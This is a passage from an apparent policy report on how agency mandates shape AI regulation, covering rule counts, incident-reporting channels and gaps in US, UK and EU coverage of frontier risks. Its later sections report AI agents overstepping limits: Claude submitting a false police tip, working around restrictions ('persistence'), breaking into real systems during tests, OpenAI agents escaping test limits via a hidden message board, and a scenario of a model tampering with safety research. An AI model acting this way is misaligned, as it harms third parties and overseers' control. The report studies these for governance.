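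Every agency's account of AI risk is incomplete, so incompleteness alone is a weak objection to any one of them. But dividing the work among agencies succeeds only if other bodies cover what each one leaves out. This suggests that an agency's reframing distorts a risk when it omits a part that no other body covers.

To apply the test, someone should first write down how the harm comes about, from the model's training to the injury, without asking whose job it is. They should then mark the parts that the agency would not ask about, record or be able to change. For each of these parts, another body should have both the power and the duty to act, and the information should be able to reach it.

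How much harm an agency does by defining AI risk narrowly can depend on what other agencies are responsible for. The European Central Bank's July 2026 letter to banks left out how developers train and release their models, but the EU's AI Act gives the AI Office responsibility for part of that. If the AI Office does its job, the omission does little damage and can be a sensible division of labour. The British authorities had left out much the same things in May, but the UK's AI Security Institute has no power to compel a developer to change a model, so there the omission can distort how AI risk is understood.

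The renamed institutes also differ in how far other regulators cover bias in their place. When the British institute stopped focusing on bias, the country's equality and data protection regulators still had powers over discrimination, so the change did not necessarily weaken oversight much. In the United States, the new centre and the FTC both moved away from the issue. Federal laws on employment and lending still apply, and the Massachusetts Attorney General settled a case in 2025 with a student loan company over a discriminatory AI model. But the FTC is now trying to limit what states can require of AI developers, which could weaken the bodies that would take over the work it has dropped.

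The test misses harms that nobody has thought of, and it does not show whether an omission deserves action. A government might know that some adults depend on companion chatbots and still decide not to intervene.

### Evidence that could settle the question

Internal drafts would be the most direct evidence of the cause. If an agency's technical staff had written about pathogens and its lawyers had cut the passage, the law would be a plausible cause. If the passage had survived legal review and a political appointee had removed it, politics would be. If nobody had ever written it, the staff may have lacked the expertise or thought the subject was someone else's responsibility. Such drafts rarely become public. British and American freedom of information laws let agencies withhold confidential legal advice and many internal discussions, and agencies seldom explain why they chose not to examine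 a subject.

Researchers could also test this with an experiment. They could tell a randomly chosen half of the staff at several agencies to assume that their agency had wider powers, then give everyone the same file on an AI incident and ask them to describe the risk. If that half described the risk more broadly than the others, legal limits would be part of the explanation. If bank supervisors still wrote about banks and privacy officials still wrote about data, that would suggest that training and sense of mission matter more. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI regulators, who have little time for it and may be wary of the results.

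Europe's data protection authorities come close to a natural experiment, because they enforce the same regulation with different budgets and staff, under different governments. They have disagreed about whether language models contain personal data. However, the one-stop-shop rule sends many of the largest AI cases to Ireland, which leaves researchers with few decisions to compare.

The best evidence on whether the mandate is the cause would come from a statute that changed while an agency's leaders and staff stayed the same. Such cases are rare because legislatures usually change a law when politics has changed too, and they often provide new money and people with it. The UK may soon offer one, if Parliament brings all chatbots under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom's 2026 paper on AI companions would show how the regulator described them before it had the new powers. But the Grok scandal that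 led to the proposal also changed what the public expects of Ofcom, so the law's effect would be hard to separate from the scandal's.

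## What do counts of AI rules show about inherited mandates?

Anyone who thinks mandates shape AI regulation can find cases that support the idea. In 2026, two research teams took a more systematic approach and counted AI rules across hundreds of documents. Schwab and colleagues went through the laws, bills, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared U.S. federal documents with experts' views of which sectors are most vulnerable to AI risks.

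### Old bodies in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on four subjects: assessing severe risks, testing AI, banning certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They counted a document only if it defined general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or contained rules aimed at risks specific to it. They found 101 documents and divided them into 382 provisions, roughly one for each section that requires, recommends or forbids something. Only 85 of the 382 are in binding law that is in force. The rest are in guidance, strategies and bills.

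These instruments name 144 public bodies, and 113 of them existed before they took on any AI role. Governments have since given 84 of those a formal AI mandate, while the other 29 deal with AI without one. The remaining 31 bodies were created for AI, and only four of them have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan office that has so far only been proposed in a bill.

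The figure of 113 is weaker evidence than it looks. Governments seldom set up a new agency for a new technology, so most of the bodies would be old whether or not mandates affect how they see AI. Many also have broad remits, since 53 of the 144 are ministries and departments, compared with 48 that are sector regulators or data protection authorities. The new bodies' limited powers matter more, because a risk that no older agency's law covers will probably end up with an institute that can study it but can't issue orders.

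These jurisdictions' prohibitions offer better evidence of inheritance. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 ban a use of AI, 24 ban an ability and 13 ban a harmful result. Schwab and colleagues found the most prohibitions where a country already had a suitable law to build on, such as criminal law or online safety law. Manipulation and children's safety are well covered, but only one prohibition concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. We would expect this pattern if old laws steer new ones, but also if legislators respond to harms that voters have already seen, and the counts can't separate the two explanations.

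### Rules that arrive quickly and stop early

Twenty-five of the 101 instruments govern a single sector, and they contain 97 of the 382 provisions. Finance has the most provisions, with 21, followed by digital services with 17 and criminal law with 12. Health has 8. Schwab and colleagues classified instruments by subject, not by issuer, so the Dubai financial centre's data protection rules on autonomous systems count as horizontal. Agencies with narrow mandates therefore issued somewhat more than 97 provisions.

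Only 25 of the sector provisions apply to the provider of an AI system or model, and only four call for an evaluation of the general-purpose model itself. Three of those four are in Singapore's healthcare guidance and one is in a report by the UK's competition authority, neither of which is enforceable.

Financial guidance can have force without being law. None of the five financial instruments is a statute, yet Schwab and colleagues class 15 of the 21 provisions in these instruments as enforceable, out of only 55 enforceable recommendations in the whole dataset. They attribute this to the relationship between a supervisor and the firms it licenses. A bank may face no consequences for ignoring a ministry's advice to the public, but it can expect questions at its next inspection if it ignores guidance from its own supervisor. An expert who reviewed the findings for the United Arab Emirates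 said that a bank could risk its licence by disregarding the central bank's guidance on AI.

The other enforceable provisions come from Israel, South Korea and the United Kingdom, where the instrument is the joint statement on frontier AI. India's financial instrument contains none because it is an advisory committee's report, not an instruction from the supervisor.

However, the 15 provisions are enforceable only in a limited sense. Schwab and colleagues labelled a recommendation enforceable if the body behind it had enforcement powers, even if it had never used them for this purpose. South Korea's guidelines qualify, although *FSC Holds Meeting on AX with Financial Companies* (Financial Services Commission, 2026), which announced a revised version in June, describes them as self-regulatory and recommends that companies apply them "on a discretionary basis". *FSC sets human accountability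 standards for financial sector AI* (Libatique, 2026) reports that binding rules may follow. Korean banks may well feel bound by the guidelines already, but the coding can't show whether they do.

The coding can also miss pressure on companies. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Another expert said that Chile's consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI, and that chatbots on commercial websites now identify themselves as AI.

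Schwab and colleagues describe regulating AI by sector as a trade-off. A sector regulator can act quickly because it doesn't need a new statute, and firms take it seriously because they already answer to it. But its rules apply only to those firms, and guidance is easier to withdraw than a law. This approach works well for a bank's chatbot that gives customers bad advice, but poorly for a fault in a model that firms in every industry rent.

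Older regimes can also provide useful methods. The Emirati central bank tells financial firms to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year, an ordinary practice for checking suppliers. Most of the testing provisions in the dataset let organisations check themselves, but independent checks are more common where financial or data protection regulators are involved.

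### A reporting channel keeps its old trigger

A duty to report incidents works only if it specifies what triggers a report, who receives it, how long a firm has to send it, and what happens if the firm doesn't.

Without an addressee, a firm has nowhere to send its report, and without a trigger, it can't tell when it must send one. If there is no deadline, the firm is never clearly late. If there is no consequence for failing to report, a firm that would rather keep quiet can do so.

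Schwab and colleagues found only 27 provisions that require or recommend some form of incident reporting, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none of their own. Only three of these provisions include both a fixed deadline and a consequence. Two are in EU law, and the third is a Brazilian rule for courts that use generative AI. Even the EU's reporting duty for developers of models with systemic risk has no fixed deadline in the law itself, although a voluntary code sets deadlines for developers that sign it.

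Some governments save time by using an existing reporting channel. Eight of the 27 provisions use channels built for financial crime, cyber incidents, breaches of personal or health data, or harmful online content. The recipient is already in place, and staff at the regulated firms know where to send reports. An established channel may even be better than a new one. Some financial rules, for example, require firms to look for a common cause behind separate incidents, but none of the AI instruments do.

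The difficulty lies in what triggers a report, as Agarwal and Nene found in Indian telecoms. Suppose a health insurer uses a general-purpose model to sort claims, and for months the model wrongly puts urgent operations at the back of the queue. Several patients die waiting. Because there was no data breach, outage or suspicious payment, a country with working channels for reporting all three could still receive no report about the deaths.

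South Korea is the only jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU with a horizontal AI law that places binding duties on developers. Neither that law nor its implementing decree created a channel for reporting serious incidents. The only reporting provision that Schwab and colleagues found is in the financial guidelines, under which financial companies should immediately tell their supervisor about an AI incident that could become a systemic risk. These reports go through the existing system for financial incidents. The provision sets no fixed deadline and no consequence for failing to report, and it doesn't apply to hospitals or AI developers.

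The Korean reporting trigger is unusually broad in that it covers incidents that *may* occur as well as those that have, so a bank should report a near miss. Under the EU's voluntary code, developers report a near miss to the AI Office only if they judge it serious enough to undermine their own safety case. The Korean government was consulting on a notice under its AI law that might fill part of the gap for the most powerful models.

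In India, much of the reporting goes to the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government's cybersecurity agency. Its *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026) describes the threat from AI mainly as faster and more convincing cyberattacks, along with attacks on AI systems. In June, CERT-In followed it with *Guidelines regarding AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Protection and Response Requirements* (2026), for companies that supply technology to Indian organisations. Under these guidelines, a supplier that learns of an AI-assisted attack on its products should immediately notify CERT-In and the affected customers.

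Schwab and colleagues treat this as an old channel partly adapted to AI, since the guidelines mention AI-assisted attacks alongside India's six-hour reporting rule. The adaptation is modest, because the six-hour rule dates from 2022 and still covers cyber incidents in general, while the new request about AI-assisted attacks sets no deadline in hours. Both apply only to security problems, so neither would cover the insurer's model.

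India also shows that the lack of a penalty can be deliberate. The government plans a national database where firms can report AI incidents without fear of being penalised, and the committee on AI in finance recommended leniency towards firms that report in good faith. This approach may well produce more reports than fines would, at least from firms that aren't trying to hide something.

Israel is the best example of a regulator changing what triggers a report while keeping the existing reporting channel. In September 2025, its anti-money-laundering authority published a document on criminals' use of generative AI and deepfakes. According to *New Israeli Regulatory Requirement*, a summary by the law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande, the authority now wants banks and other reporting firms to file a report when they suspect money laundering or terrorist financing involving these tools, whether the target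 is the firm itself or one of its customers. The authority described a Hong Kong case in which a gang used deepfakes to pass identity checks at 30 banks and laundered more than $1.2 million.

The authority had found no widespread abuse of this kind in Israel, so it changed what firms should report before a local scandal forced it to. The change needed no new statute, and officials can now separate the AI-related reports from the rest. But the new trigger still belongs to the law on financial crime. It covers a customer who uses a fake face, but if a bank's own AI model closes alerts without processing their contents, the trigger applies only if someone suspects that a criminal took advantage of it.

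| Reporting provision | Addressee | Trigger | Period | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU law on models with systemic risk | AI Office | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Fines |
| South Korea's financial guidelines | Financial supervisor | AI incident that could become systemic, including one that has not yet happened | "Immediately" | None |
| India's CERT-In guidelines, restating the 2022 rule | CERT-In | Cyber incident | Six hours | None in the guidelines |
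| Israel's anti-money-laundering document | Anti-money-laundering authority | Suspected financial crime involving generative AI | No fixed number of hours or days | None in the document |

### American documents and the experts' ratings

Hung and colleagues asked whether the sectors that most need attention get the most of it in US federal documents on AI. They used 684 documents from an archive kept by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group. The latest major activity on each document, such as its proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. Each document had scores for how thoroughly it covered 14 sectors and 24 types of AI risk.

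Breadth is the share of all documents that mention a sector or risk. Depth is the share of those documents that cover it in detail, which usually means at least a paragraph on specific measures. Finance, for example, appears in 93 of the 684 documents, a breadth of about 14 per cent. Of those 93, 36 cover it in detail, a depth of about 39 per cent.

The ratings of need came from an earlier survey of 272 experts, who answered anonymously in three rounds. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk. Hung and colleagues then calculated a divergence score, the distance between the experts' rating and the attention a sector gets.

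Fraud in the financial sector shows how the divergence is calculated. The experts' median rating was 5, the maximum, which converts to 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 160 documents that mention fraud and scams, about 32 (20 per cent) also mention finance, so coverage is 0.2. The divergence is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the experts' median rating had been 3, which converts to 0.5, the same coverage would have produced a divergence of 0.3. Each sector's score combines the divergences for all 24 risks and gives extra weight to large gaps. A second version of the score also accounts for depth.

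Finance had the largest gap on breadth. The experts gave it the maximum median rating for 17 of the 24 risks, but it appeared in fewer than 30 per cent of the documents on any broad category of risk. When the researchers also included depth, finance and healthcare had the largest gaps. National security appeared in 415 documents and public administration in 392, far more than finance or healthcare.

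The sectors that appeared in the fewest documents were less surprising. Hotels, restaurants and other personal services appeared in 33, and management and administrative support appeared in 36, none of which covered it in detail. The most mentioned risks included the security of AI systems, which came up in 332 documents. Interactions between several AI agents came up in 9, the devaluation of human work in 16, and the concentration of power in 21. No document discussed the welfare of AI systems. Fewer than half of the documents that mentioned any given risk treated it in detail.

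A sector with the top rating for a risk would get a divergence score of zero only if it appeared in every document on that risk, but there is little reason for a bill about scam calls to pensioners to mention hospitals. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the scores as a ranking of sectors, not as a measure of how much regulation is missing.

The bigger problem is that the archive mostly excludes general laws that don't mention AI, and finance and healthcare have more of those than most sectors. Bank supervisors have usually dealt with AI by applying rules they already had. A large gap for finance could therefore mean that the federal government has neglected the sector, or that its regulators already had enough power and saw little need to write about AI. The score would be the same either way, even though the two explanations have opposite implications for whether old mandates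 are adequate. The documents also predate Mythos, which prompted much new writing about AI and banks.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced the scores. An earlier project chose it after comparing several models and human reviewers on six documents, a small test for a system that then produced the nearly 26,000 sector and risk scores used here. A few mistakes would hardly affect the contrast between 415 documents on national security and 93 on finance, but they could easily change the findings for a risk that appears in only nine. Schwab and colleagues also used a language model for about 80 per cent of their records, though a researcher checked each of its suggestions against the original text.

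Both datasets mix bills with laws. Schwab and colleagues label each instrument's legal status, so a reader can exclude the bills, but the American scores give a bill that never passed the same weight as a major executive order.

### Could something other than the mandate explain the counts?

Both teams studied documents, so neither can show what regulators do. A supervisor might question banks about AI every week and publish nothing, or publish excellent guidance and never open a case. Schwab and colleagues also left out defence, national security, and laws that don't deal specifically with general-purpose AI.

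Schwab and colleagues' choice of jurisdictions makes it especially hard to isolate the effect of mandates. None of the twenty hosts a leading AI developer, so any agency there would struggle to reach one, whatever its law covered. Horizontal rules rarely reach developers either. Of 136 provisions on testing and checking AI, only two are binding rules that apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. The weak reach of sector rules may therefore be due as much to where developers are based as to inherited mandates. Schwab and colleagues present the link between older institutions and rules about the use of AI as a hypothesis for others to test.

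Hung and colleagues sorted documents by the sector they discuss, not by the agency that wrote them. An FDA paper on medical software and a senator's bill about hospitals both count towards healthcare, so the results can't show whether the FDA describes the same risk differently from the FTC.

Mandates don't explain every difference in the twenty-jurisdiction data. Schwab and colleagues compared how four governments wrote rules about loss of control. The UAE's ethics principles say that AI should not hurt or deceive people on its own initiative. A checklist from the Australian state of New South Wales covers limits on self-replication and a working off switch. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and the EU's voluntary code says a developer should not proceed if the risk is unacceptable. All four documents are about AI in general, so sector mandates can't explain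 these large differences.

A fairer test would compare agencies within one country, where the developers are equally far away from all of them. The United Kingdom is a reasonable place to start because Schwab and colleagues found sixteen instruments there and recorded who issued each one. A researcher could check whether the country's financial, online safety and competition authorities describe the same model fault differently. Sixteen instruments are too few to support a firm conclusion, but they would provide direct evidence on the question.

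## Which frontier-model risks fall between agency mandates?

In February 2024, the British government conceded that existing regulators' remits might not deal effectively with highly capable general-purpose models. It explained that most existing rules apply to the firms that use a model, and that those firms may be poorly placed to find or reduce risks that begin with the developer. The government suggested that new duties on developers might work better, but it chose to rely on voluntary measures first and to legislate only if those proved inadequate.

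Whether the government was right depends on the risk. For each risk, the four questions about reach, trigger, harms and remedies help identify the agency whose mandate comes closest to covering it and where that mandate stops. An incident from 2026 shows how quickly these questions can stop yielding answers.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Its entry indicated that the sender might have information about one of the murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the model's job was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out.

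The police learned of it 81 days later, when Anthropic notified them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Officers then found the tip in the site's records, already marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached an investigator. On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers several kinds of misbehaviour, including sending sensitive forms to real websites. Some cases involved federal, state or local government sites. Anthropic briefed the White House on those cases, notified each agency, and judged that the real-world impact had been minimal.

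California's Senate Bill 53 is the law that came closest to requiring a report. Anthropic is based in the state, and the law requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) lists loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", among these incidents. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A spam tip fits none of these descriptions. Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, also may not have been trained with enough computing power to count as a frontier model.

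Even if the law had applied, the deadline would have run from when the developer discovered the incident, not from 18 July. The statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, so a developer that took two months to notice an incident could still meet the deadline.

Other agencies had even less basis to act. The Federal Trade Commission runs no reporting system for AI incidents. Data breach laws did not apply because no data had leaked. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, such as deaths or serious damage to property. The Philadelphia police could investigate a crime, and Pennsylvania makes it an offence to pretend to have information about a crime while knowing that one has none. A person who typed the same words might have faced a charge, but there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic knew what the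 model was sending.

Even if the tip had got through and detectives had spent a week questioning an innocent man, California's trigger would not have been met, because nobody would have been physically hurt.

The behaviour behind the spam tip is a better reason to want a report than the tip itself, which hardly merits an official's time. Anthropic said that most of the cases it disclosed were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. An agency that received such cases from every developer could find out whether this behaviour was becoming more common. Without such reporting, the public learned only about the cases Anthropic decided to publish.

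### Loss of control

Stronger evidence than the Philadelphia tip emerged in July 2026. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had got past their test limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the real internet. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions across ten of its own test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues.

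These cases fall short of the worst fears. The developers could still switch the agents off, and the faulty set-up explains much of what happened at Anthropic. But developers can only stop incidents they have noticed, and Anthropic did not find one of the four Claude incidents, which happened in January, until August at the earliest.

In the United States, the nearest federal body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models by agreement and has no statutory power to demand access or order changes. California can require a report, but mostly after someone has been hurt. In her letter, Onwurah asked the minister what reporting requirements applied to incidents like OpenAI's and whether they were adequate. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting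 among the gaps in British law.

The EU does more than either country. Under the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents, and the AI Office can fine those that don't. The act's voluntary code lists loss of control as a risk to assess. Because the reporting duty depends on serious harm, the act mostly leaves out a model's escape that someone catches in time.

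### Models that only the developer uses

Sector regulators can usually act only when a product is on the market or a licensed firm is using it. A model that a company uses only for its own research meets neither condition, though it may be the most capable model in existence.

In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic described how a model with extensive access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of AI safety research. This could endanger the public later if the altered results persuaded the company that its next model was safe. The evidence for this scenario is weaker than for escapes during testing. Anthropic's October report covered internal use as well as tests, but the cases in it did little damage.

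California gets limited information about internal deployment, because large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models and send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, amendments removed these assessments from the public disclosure rules and made the summaries confidential. The office can learn of a risk, but the law does not let it order a developer to stop using the model. In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute gets access to an internal model only if the developer agrees.

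The EU's position on unreleased models is less clear. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the AI Act's threshold for computing power, which can happen well before release. Most of the developer's other duties depend on putting the model on the market, and the act excludes research and development before that point. The act's recitals treat some internal uses as equivalent to a release, such as those essential to a product the company sells. A company that kept its best model only for research would have a good argument that the recitals didn't cover it.

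### Help with biological and chemical weapons

Governments regulated dangerous materials long before AI. American laboratories that hold certain pathogens and toxins must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, run jointly by the health and agriculture departments, and the FBI investigates people who plot to use them. In the United Kingdom, the Health and Safety Executive oversees laboratories that work with dangerous organisms, while the police and MI5, the domestic security service, deal with plots. These agencies have strong powers, but only over people who hold the materials or are trying to get them, and a model that explains how to grow a pathogen contains no material for an inspector to find.

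This gap matters more if would-be attackers are held back mainly by a lack of know-how, because laboratory rules apply only after they have acquired it. If the main obstacle is obtaining and handling the material, those rules already provide most of the protection.

The evidence from 2026 shows that safeguards can fail, but not that an attack is likely. In tests where models operated a computer through its screen, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly supported efforts to develop chemical weapons "in small ways", according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. The Commons business committee cites the head of MI5, who spoke in October about rogue actors' interest in using AI for biological weapons. Neither source measures how much a model adds to what a patient person could find in a library.

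Applying California's law raises much the same question. According to Mayer Brown (2025), its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can get elsewhere in substantially similar form. That exclusion is sensible for facts but hard to apply when someone uses a model for hours to troubleshoot a laboratory culture that keeps dying.

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to assess this risk if its model is general-purpose and poses systemic risk. The hypothetical model trained only on the genomes of viruses and bacteria, to which data protection law would barely apply, might fall outside the AI Act too. It does one kind of task, so it may not count as general-purpose. The act's list of high-risk systems covers uses such as hiring and policing, but not pathogen design.

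### Offensive cyber capability

More agencies deal with hacking than with any other frontier-model risk. In the US, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helps organisations defend themselves and the FBI investigates intrusions. In the UK, the National Cyber Security Centre gives advice and the police handle crimes. Sector regulators are also involved, and financial regulators have told banks to repair their systems faster. Nearly all of this effort goes into protecting the targets. None of these bodies has a standing duty to judge whether a model is too good at hacking to release, or a clear power to hold it back.

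In a House of Lords debate in June, a peer complained that the government was passing cybersecurity legislation that covered many sectors but had hesitated to do the same for AI safety (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

This risk has the best evidence of the six. The four Claude incidents involved real break-ins, and Anthropic's Mythos had already alarmed bank supervisors on several continents. The Claude models in those tests ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released products, so the incidents show what the models could do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

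EU law requires developers of models in the systemic-risk class to assess the risk of cyberattacks and protect their models from theft. It offers less protection against a criminal who has already downloaded a capable model, or against a smaller model that falls below that class but was trained specifically for hacking.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone can keep a copy, run it privately and retrain it to stop refusing requests. If someone later discovers that the model gives dangerous help, the developer cannot recall those copies. The Commons business committee points out that Chinese developers increasingly release models this way, and that such models are easy to adopt and difficult to control afterwards.

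The US Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive technology, but its rules generally don't apply to published technology. In January 2025 the department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted open models, and in May the department announced that it was dropping it. No British agency has a duty to review a model before its release.

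The AI Act applies to open models with systemic risk, so their developers should assess the dangers before publishing. The AI Office can tell a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but by then people will have their own copies. It could also be hard to fine a developer in China with no European office.

Stealing a model's weights has the same result as publishing them. Under California's law, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's best model, the developer would have nothing to report to the state under that heading until someone was hurt, when a report would be least useful. Schwab and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison in which Gomez and colleagues found that neither California's law nor the AI Act lets an incident be escalated on the grounds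 that its harm would be irreversible.

### Failures that show only across many cases

Anthropic's search for its own incidents shows how hard these failures are to find. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what its models had done, and found three break-ins. That search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had picked out and found no other case as serious.

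All four break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Someone who had seen only one could have called it an isolated intrusion, because the common source was apparent only from the whole set. An agency would want to know whether that partner had built tests for other developers, and whether the escapes at OpenAI and the AI Security Institute had anything in common with Anthropic's, but no agency had a duty to ask.

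The Federal Trade Commission could have used its power to demand the same documents from many companies, as it did with companion chatbots, but it was not required to. In the United Kingdom, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) finds that many regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body co-ordinates them. The EU's AI Office is better placed because it receives serious-incident reports from every developer of a model with systemic risk. But Gomez and colleagues found that neither the AI Act nor California's law provides for combining related incidents that are each too small to report.

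### How far each jurisdiction covers the risks

In the table, "covered" would mean that an agency has both the power and the duty to act on the whole of a risk. "Partly covered" means that an agency has both for part of the risk, and "uncovered" means that no agency has both for any part.

| Risk | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Partly covered: California gets reports, mostly after injury; the federal centre tests by agreement | Uncovered: the AI Security Institute tests by agreement | Partly covered: AI Office, but few near misses reach it |
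| Internal deployment | Partly covered: California gets confidential summaries and cannot halt use | Uncovered: the institute sees what developers show it | Partly covered: AI Office, with most duties tied to release |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Partly covered: laboratory regulators and the FBI stop at materials and plotters | Partly covered: Health and Safety Executive and police, with the same limit | Partly covered: AI Office, but perhaps not for a specialised biology model |
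| Offensive cyber capability | Partly covered: cyber agency and FBI protect targets and pursue attackers | Partly covered: National Cyber Security Centre and police do the same | Partly covered: AI Office, but not for models below the systemic-risk class |
| Irreversible release of weights | Uncovered: Commerce Department's export rules stop at publication | Uncovered: no agency reviews releases | Partly covered: AI Office, which cannot retrieve copies |
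| Failures across many models | Uncovered: the FTC may ask but need not | Uncovered: no co-ordinating body | Partly covered: AI Office, with no duty to combine small incidents |

No cell is marked "covered". The EU's advantage comes almost entirely from one law that applies across sectors, and the American entries for the first two risks depend on a single state. "Partly covered" also applies to very different measures. Police who can arrest someone for plotting an attack do much more about weapons than California does about internal deployment by filing a confidential summary.

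### Ten gaps in British law

The Commons business committee, whose members come from three parties, listed what it thought the United Kingdom lacked:

1. definitions of acceptable harms and thresholds for risk
2. statutory powers to get access to models
3. independent checks on developers' safety claims
4. adequate controls on training, containment and internal deployment
5. evidence of safety before release
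6. mandatory incident reporting
7. powers to restrict or halt deployment
8. adequate safeguards for irreversible releases
9. adequate liability and redress
10. adequate protection for whistleblowers

The committee's list gives details of what the government admitted in general terms in 2024. Nearly three years after that admission, the committee wrote that the country still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It pointed out that the AI Security Institute "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that a developer will share a new model before release or act when the institute disagrees about the model's safety.

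The first gap may be the hardest to fill. An agency that could halt a model but had no definition of acceptable risk would have to invent a standard for each case, and a developer could fairly object in court. The committee thinks the government should decide which risks society accepts and answer to Parliament for that decision.

Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and the committee acknowledges that this puts them outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could still set conditions for selling a model in the United Kingdom, but it would have much more trouble controlling training or internal deployment in California.

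The Joint Committee on Human Rights had published its own report two months earlier. As its remit would suggest, it concentrated on discrimination, privacy and people's right to a remedy, while the business committee wrote about trust, growth and model access. The contrast is a small example of how mandates shape priorities within Parliament. Yet both committees found that the law fails to target the companies that create AI systems.

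### The NSA asks developers to stop

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes for the American government and protects the government's own. From the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

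The NSA asked three companies for a pause. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed sources who said all three had agreed, Anthropic in October and Google in November. VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had. On 2 December, the NSA and technology companies announced that one or more important cryptographic protocols were weaker than previously believed. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

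The request has no obvious legal basis. The NSA's mandate covers foreign intelligence and the security of the government's most sensitive systems, but includes no general authority to license private research. The agency has since drafted rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let it see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, how the government would impose them or which agency would enforce them.

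Other laws might support parts of such a regime. The Commerce Department's export controls can apply when a company shares sensitive technology with foreign staff, even inside the United States. The rules on classified information mostly cover what the government owns, produces or controls, so a company's proof does not become classified just because it is dangerous. The government can impose secrecy on a patent application, but someone who finds a way to break a code does not have to apply for a patent. In the early 1980s the NSA relied on a voluntary scheme in which cryptographers sent it their papers before publication. In the 1990s the government tried and failed to control the use and export of advanced encryption programs.

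So the pause seems to have depended on the companies' consent. They had reasons to agree, including a shared fear that China might steal the work. They may also have wanted to stay on good terms with the government, which had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced model in June. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government had "correctly" taken for itself the decision about who sees such research and when.

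This case could support the view that agencies need fewer new statutes. An agency with expertise and a strong interest saw a serious risk and got a response within months, faster than most legislatures act. According to VandeHei, the NSA also examines other unreleased models and occasionally slows them, which he describes as "like a secret regulatory regime".

A developer can refuse an NSA request to pause research or quietly resume the work, and outsiders can't check whether the agency asked for too much. The pause has set Anthropic back nearly two months, one of Reuters' sources said, at a time when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, expects foreign companies to do the research that Americans can't. The NSA also has mixed motives, because it breaks codes and might prefer to keep some weaknesses secret. However, it issued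 its public warning sooner than the companies had expected.

Even if no legal power supported the request, it fits the NSA's mission because the agency makes and breaks codes. The NSA would have much less reason to take an interest in a false murder tip, or in a model that had tampered with its developer's safety research.

### Existing crimes and deliberate gaps

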